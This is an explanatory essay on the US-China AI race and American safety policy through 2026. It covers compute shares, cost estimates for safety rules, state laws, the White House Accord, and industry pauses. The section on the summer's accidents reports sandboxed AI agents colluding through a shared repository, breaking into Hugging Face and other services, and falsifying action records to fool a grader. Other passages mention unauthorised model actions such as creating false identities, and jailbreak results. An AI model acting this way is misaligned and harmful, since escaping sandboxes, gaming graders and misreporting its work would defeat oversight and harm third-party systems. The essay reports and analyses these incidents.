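America is much further ahead in chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years. Each of the largest American cloud companies owned more than that, and China's share was falling. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that the estimate doesn't include smuggled chips.

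Chinese factories are unlikely to make up the difference soon. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the Chinese company Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. By 2028, that figure could be around 1% if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander, who writes about AI risk, estimates that America has about ten times as much compute as China, which he thinks is worth a lead of one to two years. The measured lead in models is well under a year, and copying probably explains much of the difference. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek had a similar model four months later. Arbel and Tokson also cite Anthropic's evidence that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts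 to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

Some Americans fear that China has other advantages that will soon let it speed up. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, examines several of them:

- **Talent:** of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones.
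- **Electricity:** China generates about twice as much as America, but power is useful for AI only if a company has chips to run on it.
- **Data:** companies in both countries train on much the same public internet, only about 1.1% of which is in Chinese.

Qian's answer on electricity depends on the chip shortage continuing. If China learned to make good chips in large numbers, its ability to build power stations quickly would become an advantage. That is a reason to watch Chinese chip production more closely than the monthly rankings of models.

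### Whether safety rules would use up the lead

The main American safety bills require the largest developers to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results. Alexander estimates that two nonprofits that do similar tests have budgets of roughly $5 million and $15 million a year, so he allows $25 million for a large company. Training a model such as GPT-6 might cost $25 billion or more, which makes the tests about a thousandth of that.

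People at AI companies told Alexander that paperwork, staff and delay would bring the figure closer to 1%. He adds another 1% for laws that safety campaigners might ask for next, such as requirements for outside audits and tracking devices on chips.

His numbers can also be converted into time. If ten times the compute is equivalent to one to two years, a 2% increase in cost would cause a delay of log₁₀(1.02), or 0.0086, times that, which is three to six days. A 10% increase would cause a delay of two weeks to a month.

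Selling advanced chips to China could shorten America's lead far more than safety rules would. Alexander cites calculations that such sales could cut America's compute advantage from at least tenfold to about twofold. By the same conversion, that would shorten the lead by at least eight months, about 80 times as much as the safety rules would. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), the US government used to presume it would refuse sales of chips up to the class of Nvidia's H200, but in January 2026 it began to consider them case by case. Someone who opposes safety rules to protect the lead should object much more strongly to large chip sales.

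Rohit Krishnan agrees with most of these points but not with the conclusion. In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he argues that counting only the salaries of safety staff understates their effect on a company, because other teams have to wait for them, consult them and change plans. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees work in its legal department, and Krishnan thinks they slow the company by much more than 2.5%, their share of its staff. He also warns that rules tend to accumulate, as they did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

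Krishnan is right that delay and friction can cost more than salaries, but he doesn't measure either, and the estimate of 1% already includes some allowance for them. The companies have also accepted much larger costs without any law requiring them to. OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers. If it covered all of the company's work, the loss would be one to two months by the same conversion.

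Safety rules might even lengthen America's lead. Alexander points out that California's law requires companies to describe how they protect their model weights from theft, and that tracking devices would make chips harder to smuggle. Krishnan replies that companies already guard their weights and that theft doesn't seem to drive Chinese progress. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, which means extracting abilities from American models. Developers can do this through ordinary customer accounts, so protecting the weights wouldn't stop them.

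A rule that delays a rich company is harder to make up for than one that costs it money, because the company can buy more chips but can't recover lost time. Suppose a law makes companies wait three months while outsiders test each model. If the wait applies only to public release, a company can still use the model in its own research and loses little of its technical lead. If it has to finish testing each model before it starts training the next, the delays add up to nine months after three models, which could be its whole lead.

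An American pause may also shrink the lead over China by less than the length of the pause. If half of China's progress came from copying American models, a six-month pause would eventually slow China too, and the lead would shrink by about three months. China wouldn't slow down immediately, because its companies could keep learning from the American models already on sale.

The second premise is therefore false for the safety laws America has passed so far, unless friction is many times greater than company staff think. It is true, however, for a long American pause that China doesn't join.

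### What China is trying to win

China seems to prioritize using AI widely over inventing it first. Alexander calls this strategy "fast follow". China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips and accepts weaker models in the meantime. It hopes to come out ahead by putting those models to work sooner in factories, drones and public services.

*America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026) describes how widely China has adopted AI and automation. China uses more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined. It has 18 fully automated port terminals and is building 27 more, and 260 Chinese hospitals use DeepSeek's models. In a 2025 survey, 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. Some of these figures reflect a strength in automation that predates language models, but they still suggest that China's government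 expects to gain more from using AI than from building the most powerful system.

Investment suggests the same. Caixin Global reports that American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion. The comparable figure for China was about $12 billion, although this excludes state funding, which may have been several times larger. Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their best models, which Americans can then download. That would be strange if these companies were racing for a decisive advantage over the United States.

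But some Chinese developers do want to build superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that he believes in it. Krishnan adds that the Communist Party has often moved huge sums of money quickly once it saw a strategic opportunity, so its current lack of interest in superintelligence may not last. If the United States visibly raced to build superintelligence, the Party could well become interested.

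China also regulates AI, at least where the public uses it. Since 2023, its Interim Measures have required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The rules serve censorship as much as safety, and they don't cover models that a company uses only internally. They also promote Chinese-made chips, software and algorithms, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* notes. China's cabinet announced plans for a general AI law in 2023, but the country has not yet passed one.

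These rules haven't made Chinese models as safe as American ones. When American government testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models (NIST, 2025). GLM-5.2 did better in 2026, refusing most openly malicious hacking requests and resisting every publicly known hijacking attack that CAISI tried. But it never refused to build a working attack in ten tests where nobody stated a bad purpose, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did. Kimi K3's safeguards also didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

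These tests come from the government of a rival country, but they are specific enough for others to repeat, and their results are consistent with the low grades the Future of Life Institute gave most Chinese companies. They suggest that a Chinese company in the lead would currently take fewer precautions than Anthropic or OpenAI, though they don't show that China is racing for superintelligence.

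### The case for staying ahead

A serious defence of racing starts with the danger of an authoritarian government having very capable AI. Dictators today depend on soldiers, police and officials who can refuse orders, desert or rebel. If machines did most of that work, a government could watch everyone and punish dissent without many people's help. Such a government might last indefinitely, and if it also had the strongest military, it could impose its wishes on other countries.

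The hacking tests give some idea of how much a lead of months matters. American models could take over a target in about half the cases where Kimi K3 never did. If China had that advantage, America's hospitals, banks and weapons would be exposed until American models caught up. China also has far more factories than America, so with equally good models it could produce drones and robots faster. A defender of racing can reasonably say that America needs better models just to stay level.

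There is also a safety argument for racing. Someone will build these systems, and a leader who is far enough ahead can take time for precautions, as in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues. If America gives up its lead to a less careful rival, it loses some control over how dangerous the technology becomes. Amodei's position is close to this. Qian reports that he wants to slow down, but by no more than America's lead, which he wants to keep as large as possible.

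Krishnan thinks the stakes of the race with China depend on what AI becomes. If it remains a very useful tool, losing would leave America in Europe's position, which he considers bad but tolerable. If it becomes something like a god, he thinks the loss would be permanent.

### The case that there is no race to win

Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, think "race" is the wrong word. The space race ended when someone landed on the moon, but if one country builds a better AI model, its rival will match it within months. To win for good, America would have to use its temporary advantage to conquer China or permanently disable its AI industry. They argue that anyone who has this in mind should say so, because it would mean attacking a nuclear power.

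Some critics of this argument don't think AI would make it safe to attack China's nuclear weapons. Many of those weapons aren't connected to networks, so even a superb hacker couldn't reliably disable them. A country might also attack first if it believed its rival was about to gain the ability to disable its weapons. Talk of a race helps to create one, because each side sees the other's investment in AI as a threat and invests more in response.

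The economic benefits of leading may not last either, since customers switch easily between AI models and care about price as well as quality. Arbel and Tokson still want America to keep its lead by investing in chips and electricity. They also want it to judge each safety rule by its costs and benefits, as it does with rules for medicines and cars.

The main weakness in Arbel and Tokson's argument is that some technological leads last. They acknowledge that a few countries have kept theirs for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make advanced chips. They think AI is different because its methods spread through papers, products and people who change jobs. Recursive self-improvement could slow that spread if the leader stopped releasing its best models and used them only to build better ones. Arbel and Tokson doubt that this would create a lasting lead, because progress usually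 slows as the problems get harder, and it would still require chips, factories and power. That is plausible, but nobody has seen a full cycle of recursive self-improvement, so they can't rule out a lasting lead.

### Weighing an accident against a lost lead

The four premises can be combined into one condition. America should slow down if

Δp × H > Δq × K

Here Δp is how much the slowdown reduces the chance of a serious accident, and H is the harm such an accident would do. Δq is how much the slowdown raises the chance that China takes the lead, and K is the harm of a Chinese lead.

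Suppose a three-month slowdown would cut the chance of an accident from 10% to 8% and raise the chance of a Chinese lead from 10% to 15%. Let the accident do 100 units of harm and the Chinese lead 20. The slowdown then prevents 2 units of expected harm (0.02 × 100) and causes 1 (0.05 × 20), so it is worthwhile. The answer changes easily:

| Change to the example | Harm prevented | Harm caused | Slow down? |
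|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| The slowdown cuts accident risk by only 0.5 points | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| It raises the chance of a Chinese lead by 15 points | 2 | 3 | No |
| A Chinese lead is as bad as the accident | 2 | 5 | No |

Measuring the lead helps estimate only one of these inputs, Δq, which is small if the slowdown is much shorter than the lead and largest when the two are about the same length. Better benchmarks and chip counts could considerably narrow disagreement about Δq.

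Ordinary safety rules add so little to the chance of a Chinese lead (Δq) that the other inputs hardly matter. If the risk grows in proportion to the delay, a rule that causes a five-day delay would raise that chance by about 0.28 percentage points. The rule would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of an accident by more than 0.06 points, or about one in 1,800. Even if a Chinese lead were as bad as the accident, reducing the chance of an accident by 0.28 points would be enough to justify the rule.

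For a pause of several months, the answer depends mostly on the ratio of K to H and on how much the extra time would improve safety, and nobody can measure either. People who expect AI to remain an ordinary tool should assign modest values to both harms. Those who expect superintelligence should assign enormous values to both, because a system powerful enough to give China permanent control is also powerful enough to do terrible damage if its developers can't control it. People who make the China argument often assume superintelligence when they describe losing to China, but ordinary software when they describe accidents. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, for instance, has said the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment".

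If the accident could kill everyone, few people would consider a Chinese lead worse, so K is at most equal to H. A pause is then justified whenever it reduces the chance of an accident by more than it raises the chance of a Chinese lead. That condition is hard for a long pause by America alone to meet, and the pause in the example does not meet it.

The condition changes if a Chinese company in the lead would be more careless than an American one. Suppose an accident would be 20 percentage points more likely with China in the lead. A slowdown that raises the chance of a Chinese lead by 5 points then adds 1 point of accident risk (0.05 × 20), which cancels half of the 2-point reduction from slowing down. In the original example, the harm prevented falls to 1 unit, equal to the harm caused. This is the best argument for racing, and it depends on American companies being much more careful than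 Chinese ones. The tests of safeguards support that assumption, but the American companies' rushed tests and weakened promises count against it.

A larger lead should make slowing down easier to justify, because the same pause is less likely to let China overtake America. But when Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead America would have to be before it could safely slow down, nobody had a clear answer. The condition can provide one. With the harms in the original example, and no correction for carelessness, the three-month slowdown is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a Chinese lead by less than ten percentage points.

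## How the China argument has shaped American safety rules

Under President Biden, policymakers used the China argument mostly to justify keeping advanced chips from China. Since 2025 the federal government has used it mainly to oppose safety rules at home, though several states have passed such rules anyway.

### From chip controls to lobbying

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* attributes this partly to a belief that the first country to build AI that matches human abilities would gain irreversible dominance. Some of the people behind the controls also worried about the dangers of AI itself. One of them, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk at Oxford.

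Slowing China's AI development is compatible with safety rules at home, since a longer American lead leaves more time for precautions. Biden's administration wanted both, and some safety campaigners still do. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, for example, has asked for strict controls on chip exports and for technology that verifies where exported chips are.

Companies and investors cited the same rivalry with China to oppose safety rules. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers test powerful models for safety before release. Transformer reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it singled out models for their size and cost instead of how people used them.

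In early 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what its AI policy should be, and OpenAI and Anthropic each argued that beating China required roughly what they already wanted. OpenAI's reply mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal, including faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes OpenAI's warning about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Looser copyright rules would save OpenAI money however far behind China was. Anthropic asked for national security testing of models and tighter chip controls, according to the Wikipedia article *AI Action Plan*.

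Technology companies, executives and investors then spent money on politics. Meta funded a group that ran advertisements about the race with China, and the group's head argued that a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that could give China the lead in AI. The publication Transformer is not neutral, because its main funder also supports work on catastrophic risks and has close links to Anthropic, but most of this evidence comes from the companies' own public statements.

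### The end of the federal reporting duties

Biden's executive order of October 2023 had made companies tell the government about their most powerful models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order's text, published by GovInfo, required companies to report:

- their plans to train such a model, and how they would secure the training
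- who held the model weights, and how they protected them
- the results of safety tests, including tests of whether the model could help with biological weapons or hacking

These duties applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Owners also had to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ calculations a second. A cluster running at that speed, its theoretical maximum, would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ calculations.

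The order required companies to write reports, and the main cost of complying was the staff time this took. It didn't set a standard that a model had to meet or make a company wait before releasing one. Repealing it therefore saved the leading companies little money, but the government lost a legal right to learn what they were building.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said the model's success showed that Trump had been right to revoke it. But R1 can't have caused the repeal, because the Republican Party had already promised it in its 2024 platform, arguing that the order held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas.

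Three days later Trump ordered officials to find and undo whatever they could of the earlier policy. His order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for American "dominance" and AI free from "ideological bias", but does not mention China.

### The Action Plan and the fight over state laws

Rivalry is much more prominent in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025). Its first sentence describes a race for global dominance, which the plan compares to the space race. The plan tells federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding, and to limit that funding if the rules could make it less effective. It also says the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws that don't unduly restrict innovation.

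The same plan supports some safety research. According to the copy in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), it proposes a government programme on interpretability, keeping AI systems under control and making them harder to attack. The plan's reason is that the armed forces can't safely rely on systems whose behaviour they can't predict. So a government that wants to win the AI race can have good reason to pay for safety research, at least where its own military would benefit.

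In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that America would lose to China without it, and the House passed it in May as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it from the bill. Government Technology reports that members of both parties had objected to limiting states' rights.

In December 2025 Trump tried to achieve much of this by executive order. The text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says America is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". It then gives three more specific complaints about state laws:

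1. Fifty different sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups.
2. Some laws force companies to build ideological bias into their models. The example is a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms.
3. Some laws regulate business outside the state's borders.

The order created a team of government lawyers to challenge state laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" laws and to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. But a president can't repeal a state law. Only Congress or the courts can override one, and the White House's proposed law to do so had not been enacted as of July 2026.

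### Voluntary oversight and the rejection of a slowdown

By the spring of 2026 the administration was considering some oversight of its own. It prepared an order for national security reviews of frontier models, with some compulsory elements and up to 90 days for each review. CPO Magazine reports that Trump's team dropped the order at the last minute in May, after technology executives called to lobby against it. The China argument is stronger against these reviews than against a reporting duty, because a 90-day wait before each new training run could use up a good part of America's lead.

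Trump signed a milder order on 2 June. It allows companies to let the government examine advanced models early, but they need no licence or permission to release them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order puts no formal obligations on developers. Officials then agreed the details with the leading companies and kept them confidential. On 9 September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Trump asking him to publish the details.

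Three days later Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk said they shared his concerns. Trump told reporters that America was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The Indian Express reports that he also phoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang during a public event and called fears of AI taking over a "hoax".

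House Speaker Mike Johnson used the China argument more directly. He said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China", and that he would prefer companies to lead on safety.

Trump gave two reasons against a slowdown, that the danger is invented and that China would benefit. If he believes the first, he doesn't need the second, because a slowdown that prevents no harm isn't worth even a small disadvantage. Johnson's position is easier to test, because someone who sincerely held it should become more willing to slow down if China agreed to do the same.

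### The state laws that passed

California passed SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and reports on their new models, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents, according to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025). The law also protects employees who report dangers. The state's attorney general enforces it (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and the maximum civil penalty is $1 million, according to BillTrack50.

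SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same threshold as in Biden's revoked executive order. California thus restored some of the reporting requirements that the federal government had dropped, and it requires companies to make some of the information public.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, about a week after Trump's order against state laws. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. The table's sources are The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

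| Law | Main duties | Takes effect | Likely new spending by a leading company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and model reports; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | January 2026 | Small, since most already publish frameworks |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | Small, but staff must investigate incidents faster |
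| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | January 2027; audits from 2028 | Moderate, because it must pay for an audit |

None of these laws sets a minimum budget for safety. The audit is the clearest new expense. If it cost $25 million a year, the amount Scott Alexander allows for a large company's safety tests, it would add less than 4% to the roughly $700 million that Anthropic appears to spend each year on compute for safety research. The fines are no great threat either, since Anthropic takes in $1 million in less than eight minutes at its third-quarter pace.

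The laws can still change what companies do. If a company publishes a framework and then ignores it, the attorney general can sue and critics can publicize the failure. The laws should have the largest effect on companies that had done the least about safety before. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers may escape the laws in practice, since a state would struggle to enforce an audit in China.

### The White House Accord

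On 29 September 2026, about two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed a voluntary safety agreement with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as an agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text, which commits each company to four layers of checks:

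1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them independently.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies met officials on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed that by 31 December they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will introduce the controls. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies made a weaker promise about their board committees, saying only that they "will aim" to have them meet by the same day.

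The extra spending is probably modest for Anthropic and OpenAI, which already monitor their agents and have promised to give outside evaluators access. It could be much larger for xAI, where the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. But the Accord has no penalties, so a company that misses a deadline mainly risks its reputation and its relations with the White House.

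Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government neither appoints a common auditor nor prescribes a single testing method. If each company picks and pays its own auditor, the auditors will have the same reason to be lenient as the garages that inspected cars. The signatories accept that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law as the technology develops. Such a law would remove this reason for leniency only if it also stopped companies from choosing their own auditors.

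### Abiri's case against dropping safeguards

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, criticises the thinking behind much of this policy. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that every month of extra speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. He argues that if America and China each give up safeguards for fear of the other, neither gains a lasting lead and both face more danger.

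Abiri accepts national security as the goal but argues that deregulation fails to achieve it. In his view, deregulation makes sense only if a lead lasts, if rules slow companies down a lot, and if being first without safeguards makes a country safer. He rejects all three assumptions. He argues that rivals catch up within months, while the harm from missing safeguards remains. For instance, if a country stops screening orders for synthetic DNA, its own models may help terrorists who have no connection to China.

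His evidence that rules do little to slow companies comes largely from environmental law. A review he cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness, which fits the low estimated cost of the state AI laws. He also argues that car emission standards helped create Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD. This comparison is weaker, because those standards created demand for a new product, which a duty to report incidents doesn't do.

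The "mutual" part of the thesis has less support. China has kept its rules on public chatbots since 2023, and its government seems less interested than Washington in a race for superintelligence. Some evidence suggests that American talk of a race affects the Chinese debate. Transformer reported that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said the opening line of Trump's Action Plan had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. But one remark doesn't show that China has dropped a safeguard for fear of America. So far the thesis describes American federal policy better than Chinese policy.

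### The charge that safety rules serve the largest companies

Sacks instead attributes the fight over regulation to attempted regulatory capture, in which an industry, or part of it, bends regulation to its own advantage. In October 2025 he accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Vice President Vance made a related point in Paris that year, saying that onerous rules would unfairly benefit established companies.

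Fixed costs weigh more heavily on small competitors. If complying with a law cost every developer $25 million a year, that would be about 0.04% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its recent pace, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $50 million.

The state laws mostly avoid this problem. The RAISE Act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties only on companies above the same threshold. SB 53 also sets up a group to plan a public computing cluster, which would help researchers who can't afford their own. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists Anthropic as a supporter, but several trade associations that represent large technology companies opposed the bill or wanted changes. If the bill favored the biggest companies, more of them would presumably have supported it.

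The charge fits the confidential federal framework better. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House negotiated the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other large companies, and that smaller developers were unhappy that they couldn't see the rules. Big companies can gain an advantage from voluntary, private arrangements too, and this one came from an administration that says it opposes burdensome regulation.

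Sacks's critics reply that the warnings are sincere. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concludes that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it" and that the dispute is really about how dangerous the technology could become. This is probably right, but it answers only part of the charge, because a sincere company can still support rules that happen to hurt its rivals. Sacks also has interests of his own, since according to Transformer he has invested in Meta, Amazon and xAI, which all compete with Anthropic.

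When Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown in September 2026, Sacks told them to "go ahead" and stop pretending they needed anybody's permission. He added that they faced huge liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. If he thought America's lead was too fragile for any delay, he would probably have urged two of its best companies to keep going. His answer suggests that he objects less to companies slowing down than to the government making everyone slow down.

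### How much the China argument mattered

The 2022 chip controls are the clearest case of rivalry with China changing policy, since there would have been little reason for them without it. But people have since used the same rivalry to argue for selling China more chips. Sacks has said it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. Since the rivalry can be used to argue for either policy, the choice between them must have depended heavily on other beliefs and interests.

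Ordinary opposition to regulation is enough to explain the repeal of Biden's order. Republicans had promised the repeal before DeepSeek alarmed Washington, and their reasons had nothing to do with China. The attempts to override state laws have more mixed causes. Companies would prefer one set of light rules to fifty even if China had no AI industry, and state laws against algorithmic discrimination have little to do with national security. Still, talk of a race with China made the industry's request sound like a patriotic duty and probably won it some support.

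The China argument can win only so much support. Samm Sacks, a China expert at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an "open secret" in Washington that anyone could get a policy through by attaching the word China to it, but the Senate's 99–1 vote was an exception. Senators heard the warning about China and still preferred to protect their states' powers. California, New York and Illinois then passed laws that the argument, taken literally, would rule out.

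The China argument probably mattered most in September 2026, when the proposal was to slow the whole industry. America could lose its lead during a long pause, so rejecting one because of China is at least reasonable. But Trump also thought the danger was a hoax, and investors had reason to fear lower sales of chips and data centres. Without China, Trump would probably still have opposed a compulsory slowdown, though Johnson and others in Congress would have found it harder to explain their opposition.

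## Decisions to pause or slow down in 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI company to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk, who founded his own AI company that year. No leading company paused. Nobody could force them to, and a company that stopped alone would have given its rivals six months to catch up.

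Dario Amodei gives a different reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), his September essay calling for a slowdown. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. Models could not yet act coherently as agents or deceive people much, so he compares studying their alignment then to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". That is a fair point about alignment research, but the companies could also have spent six months securing their model weights or agreeing on common rules, and three years later they still had not done enough of either.

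### The halts that followed the summer's accidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could exploit software flaws. Its agents worked in sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to isolate a program from other systems. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, the agents began to communicate through a software repository that their sandboxes shared. Together they broke into Hugging Face in search of answers to the test, then altered the record of their actions to fool the automated grader. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

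On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had responded by stopping reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training* reports that, besides the break-in, the company cited early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. Staff used the two weeks to strengthen the research environments, attack them in search of weaknesses and extend monitoring to more of the work, according to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*.

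OpenAI continued smaller training runs and tests but kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold beyond the two weeks. The halt does not seem to have delayed its products for long, since Astra was on sale within five weeks of the announcement. OpenAI later disclosed that it had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

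Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that, according to Anthropic, its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. Two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused some training too. After three incidents that it disclosed in July, the company suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly suspended its own. For several weeks it also stopped using the riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Most of this training had resumed by September, but some environments were still awaiting human review or better monitoring tools.

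These halts show that companies will stop some work after an accident, when they have an obvious fault to fix and their reputations are at stake. They are weaker evidence that a company would slow down before anything went wrong.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

More than 1,200 employees of AI companies had already signed a letter asking for the means to slow AI development. OpenAI replied that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", as thezvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. On 12 September, Amodei wrote that it was time to do so.

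He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The break-in at Hugging Face had also persuaded him that a group of agents more capable than those responsible, but no better aligned, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

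Amodei bases that forecast on his own judgement, not on a measurement. His claim that the whole industry has the problem has firmer support. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by models during hacking tests, including attempts to create false online identities. Two involved an OpenAI model, and most of the rest came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. These counts do not show which model is worse, because the institute may have tested one far more than the other.

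Amodei now has an answer to his own question about what to do with the time. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives independent evaluators lasting access to its offices and systems, much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with their governments' support.
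3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, including China.

The evaluators in the first step would report incidents, check whether a company keeps its safety promises, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else.

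The evaluators' independence is open to question. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Earning $200 million a year from a client gives Accenture a reason to be lenient. The magazine also objects to METR, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face incident. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but one of its funders is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. That connection is real, but much less direct than a fee.

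### How other executives replied

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expressed support within two days. Altman went furthest by promising to let evaluators into OpenAI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Microsoft's Satya Nadella also backed the evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, arguing that each company already had enough reason to go no faster than was safe.

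Commercial interest could explain some of these replies. A slowdown that applied to everyone would tend to preserve the companies' current ranking. Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that the others will struggle to catch them. If so, those two had the most to gain from a slowdown, and Meta had good reason to object. But Musk supported the plan even though his company is also behind.

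Agreeing with an essay also requires no sacrifice. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's point that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but observes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race. He doubts that the industry should police itself at all. Amodei also wants the government involved, and the second step of his plan depends on it, so President Trump's rejection of a slowdown was a serious setback.

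### Whether rivals may lawfully agree to slow down

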